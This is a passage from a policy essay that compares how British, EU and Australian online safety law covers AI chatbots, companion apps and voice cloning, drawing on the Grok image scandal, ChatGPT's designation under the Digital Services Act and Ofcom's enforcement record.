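The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets general rules for online services and stricter ones for platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. These larger services must find and reduce "systemic risks" in the design, functioning and use of their products. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, quotes the list of risks, which includes illegal content and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The second risk is an outcome that a post, a page layout or a voice could cause, which makes the DSA the least content-focused of the three laws. The DSA also bans manipulative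 interfaces on online platforms.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order companies to remove material such as child abuse images or serious bullying of a child. It sorts other material into classes borrowed from the country's film ratings. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 apply the same approach to AI companions, requiring companies to stop children from having sexually explicit conversations with them or conversations that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The government also separately expects companies to build safety into generative AI from the start. The commissioner can fine a company for refusing to report on these expectations, but not simply for failing to meet them.

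### Whether a private conversation counts

All of these laws cover more than text and pictures. The British definition of content includes "oral communications", and the Australian definition of material includes speech and other sounds. An AI voice still falls outside the British Act, because the Act regulates what users share with each other or find by searching.

According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a standalone chatbot that writes its own replies, does not search the live internet and does not let users share those replies is outside the Act. The companion app in the second test case may well be one of these. If the app let users publish characters for others to talk to, the Act would apply, but the company could avoid it again by removing that feature, without changing the voice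 that says goodnight.

The question became pressing in the EU on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer people. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. According to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the designation is the first for any AI assistant and will probably matter to others that search the web.

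From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to users' mental well-being, but it is unclear how much of ChatGPT that covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could still be covered as one of the "related systems" the law also requires a company to assess. If they are right, OpenAI would have to consider how its expressive voices affect lonely people, even in conversations that don't retrieve anything from the web.

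A service labelled only as a search engine also falls outside the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, which binds online platforms. Even if someone showed that a ChatGPT voice hurried the word "Decline" in a consent prompt, the Commission would have to treat this as a systemic risk, a category that fits a single hurried word poorly. Stan points out, however, that the platform label would have given OpenAI a shield from liability.

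Few companion apps have close to 45 million users in the EU. Smaller services have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce. An app that only lets users talk with the company's own model is also hard to describe as a platform, because it does not publish users' material to anyone.

Australia's codes are the simplest to apply here because they explicitly cover companion chatbots, whether or not the app searches the web or lets users share anything.

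| Law | What triggers it | Where it regulates design | Private conversation with an AI voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Risk assessments, including features that keep children on a service | Covered if the service searches the web or lets users share content |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content, and systemic risks at the largest services | Risk duties and a ban on manipulative interfaces on platforms | Unsettled for ChatGPT, and mostly outside for small apps |
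| Australian Online Safety Act | Illegal and age-restricted material | Expectations about safe design, and protections for children under the codes | Covered for companion chatbots, on listed subjects and for children |

### The Grok scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed and in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

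Hardly anyone disputes that such images are illegal, so this should have been an easy case for a content rule. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where users were sharing the images, but the limits of the British Act prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service in the same way.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close this gap. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. The consultation covers chatbots, tools that act for a user, and generators of images, video and audio. Companies newly in scope would have to assess the risk of their product generating illegal material and reduce that risk. If they failed to, Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

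When it announced the consultation, the department accepted that harm from chatbots is hard to spot because they talk to one person, in private, often for hours. That fairly describes companion apps. But the proposals concern illegal content, so they would apply to a voice that urged a user to kill himself but not to one that sounded hurt when he went to bed.

The EU's difficulty was different, because X already had to assess its systemic risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argues that X had to include it, because each version of Grok was either part of X's service or a related system. X's reports also treated protecting minors largely as checking ages. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

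The Commission was still investigating in early December 2026, the week a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing Europe's existing ones. Her argument is good where the DSA already applies but weaker for Britain, where vigorous enforcement would still have left the standalone service mostly out of Ofcom's reach.

### Fines and what they were for

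Ofcom has collected very little of what it has fined providers. *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026), reports that by 6 October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Ofcom says it started with small services that pose specific risks, the vast majority of which are overseas. Some have incorporated in places that require little information about owners.

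In a typical case, Ofcom fined the provider of a porn site £700,000 in September 2026 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The site then introduced age checks, so a fine can change a company's behaviour before the company pays it.

Other services have blocked visitors from Britain or taken their sites down. Ofcom can ask a court to order other companies to stop serving a site or to block it, but only while the site is breaking the rules. A site that has blocked British visitors is no longer in breach, although it could easily open to them again. Ofcom also cannot get such an order merely because a company has not paid. Griffiths suggests changing both restrictions.

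These weaknesses resemble those of the telephone rules, and they would matter less against a companion app that depends on subscriptions and an app store.

It is unclear whether the Act has made children safer. On 3 November 2026 the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). That is an early measurement, since the government does not expect to implement the Act fully until mid-2027.

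The European Commission fines fewer but much larger companies. Its first decision under the DSA, in December 2025, fined X €120 million, and none of the three grounds was about a harmful post. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation fraud. X also ran an inadequate public archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan to fix these violations in July 2026.

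The checkmark is the closest parallel in this record to a manipulative voice. It looked like proof of who was behind an account, and people trusted accounts because of it, even though it contained no false sentence. A cloned voice also appears to prove identity. The Commission treated the checkmark as a deceptive design without needing to find anything unlawful in what the accounts posted.

Two larger fines concerned illegal goods. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million and then, in October 2026, accepted its plan for improvement. Temu will measure whether its safeguards work and examine whether its recommendations help spread illegal products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). AliExpress received a €550 million fine in July for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products, the largest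 under the DSA at that date according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). Illegal content prompted both cases, but the Commission mostly wants Temu to change how its service works.

The Commission has also challenged designs that keep people on a service. In July 2026 it objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* accuses TikTok's recommender system of drawing users into "rabbit holes". A voice that sounds hurt when someone leaves is a similar technique. However, Meta and TikTok have far more users than any companion app, and companies can still contest preliminary findings.

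In October 2025 Australia's commissioner ordered four AI companion companies, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of self-harm. The next month she announced that a company running popular "nudify" services had withdrawn them from Australia after a warning. The services kept running elsewhere.

### The same words in a different voice

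A company that checks its own companion app for harmful speech usually turns the speech into text and runs a text filter over it. In 2024, OpenAI described doing this for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's newer voice mode, by applying its existing moderation tool to transcripts of what users and the model said. The method is cheap and works well for threats, slurs and instructions for self-harm, because the harm is in the words.

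A filter that reads only transcripts must give "All right, goodnight" the same score whether the voice sounds contented or hurt, because the words are the same. If an app speaks that sentence 10,000 times in an evening and sounds hurt in 500 of the recordings, the filter can only flag all of them or none. If it flags all of them, 95% of its warnings are wrong, and someone still has to listen to the recordings to find the 500 that sound hurt.

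The same thing happens when complaints reach platforms and regulators. When users report a post, a platform can count the report, decide what to do about the post and tell the regulator. X, for example, now sends quarterly reports on suspected hate and terror content to Ofcom (2026). A man who feels guilty about saying goodnight has no post to report. If he complained anyway, whoever handled the complaint would probably read a transcript and find nothing wrong.

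Better tools could recover some of what transcripts lose. A model could flag sad-sounding farewells from the audio, or a transcription system could add notes such as "sighs". These tools would learn from human labels, and listeners often disagree about emotion. They would also need the recordings. A company that deletes audio and keeps transcripts protects its users' privacy but destroys the only evidence of how its voice sounded. Requiring it to keep hours of intimate conversation in case a regulator asks would sacrifice a lot of privacy to enforce a rule about tone. Keeping a small sample of farewells, with users' permission, would be more reasonable.

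A regulator would then need a legal category for the recording. The British lists of harmful content for children describe subjects, such as suicide, bullying and serious violence, and a polite goodnight is about none of them. The Act also has a residual category for other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Since the definition of content includes speech, Ofcom could argue that a farewell spoken to make a child feel guilty falls into this category. The argument has some appeal, but it would need evidence of significant harm, which was also the hardest condition to meet under the EU's ban on manipulative AI, and it would not protect adults.

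The DSA does not need such a category for the largest services. If OpenAI's own tests showed that a wounded tone kept dependent users talking late into the night, this would be a risk to mental well-being arising from design, whatever the words were. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. They could ask for the results of any comparison between different farewells, which would be more useful than transcripts, but they would first have to know or guess that the comparison existed.

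### What a rule about voices would miss

A synthetic voice can do serious harm in a neutral tone. If a companion calmly told a suicidal man that his family would be better off without him, the harm would come from the words, and no limit on sadness, urgency or warmth would apply. A rule against encouraging suicide covers those words in any voice, and in text too. The same goes for fraud. A flat voice can direct a pensioner to a fake investment site, and the most damaging thing the insurance agent in the first test case could do is lie about the policy.

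Content rules also cover some uses of imitation. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for not properly assessing the tactics scammers use repeatedly, including AI-generated or manipulated material in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to take measures such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. These measures would hinder the fraud however good the imitation became, while a rule about how a voice sounds would have to keep up with the technology.

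Another advantage of risk assessment is that lawmakers don't have to foresee the harm. They didn't write the DSA with talking chatbots in mind, yet it will apply to at least part of ChatGPT without an amendment. The telephone voice rule also covers AI, but only because an AI voice is still an artificial voice. If the harm had moved to text messages, the rule would not have covered it.

That flexibility depends on companies looking for harms they might prefer not to find. X wrote three reports without assessing Grok. The Commission makes a similar complaint about scam advertisements at Meta, saying the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. A company that profits from having a synthetic voice say goodnight sadly has little reason to list that as a danger. With a specific rule, such as Washington's, the company at least knows what to look for.

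### The companion and the cloned relative

The British Act currently does nothing for the man who says goodnight to his companion app if the app is a standalone product. Regulations in 2027 may bring the app under the Act, but only for illegal content. A 13-year-old would have more protection if the app let users share what it produced, because the children's duties would then apply and Ofcom could try to use the residual category. In Australia, the codes would protect her from sexual or self-harm conversations with the app, but not from its hurt voice. EU law helps the man only if he is talking to a very large service, and then only indirectly, through an assessment he will never see. The ideas in the DSA could cover the hurt tone, but most uses of it fall outside that law's jurisdiction.

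The father who hears his daughter's voice asking for money is the victim of a crime in all three places, but online safety law does not necessarily cover the call. The British Act excludes ordinary phone calls and live one-to-one voice calls made through an app. If the swindler sent a recorded voice message instead, the exemption for live calls would not apply, and the Act's duties on fraud could apply to the messaging service. On an encrypted service, though, the company could not hear the message. The DSA is also poorly suited to a private call, because nothing is published. Australia deals with scams mainly through a separate 2025 law on banks, phone companies and digital platforms.

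The makers of cloning software are easier to reach than the swindler, and Britain's consultation includes audio generators. A cloning service brought under the Act would have to assess the risk that it produces illegal content, but it would struggle to recognise that content one clip at a time. A stranger could type "I've lost my purse and I need money tonight" to commit fraud, while the daughter with motor neurone disease could type the same words for her own cloned voice as an ordinary request. The service can't tell the two apart from the words or the sound, so it would have to check whose voice it was copying and whether she had agreed.
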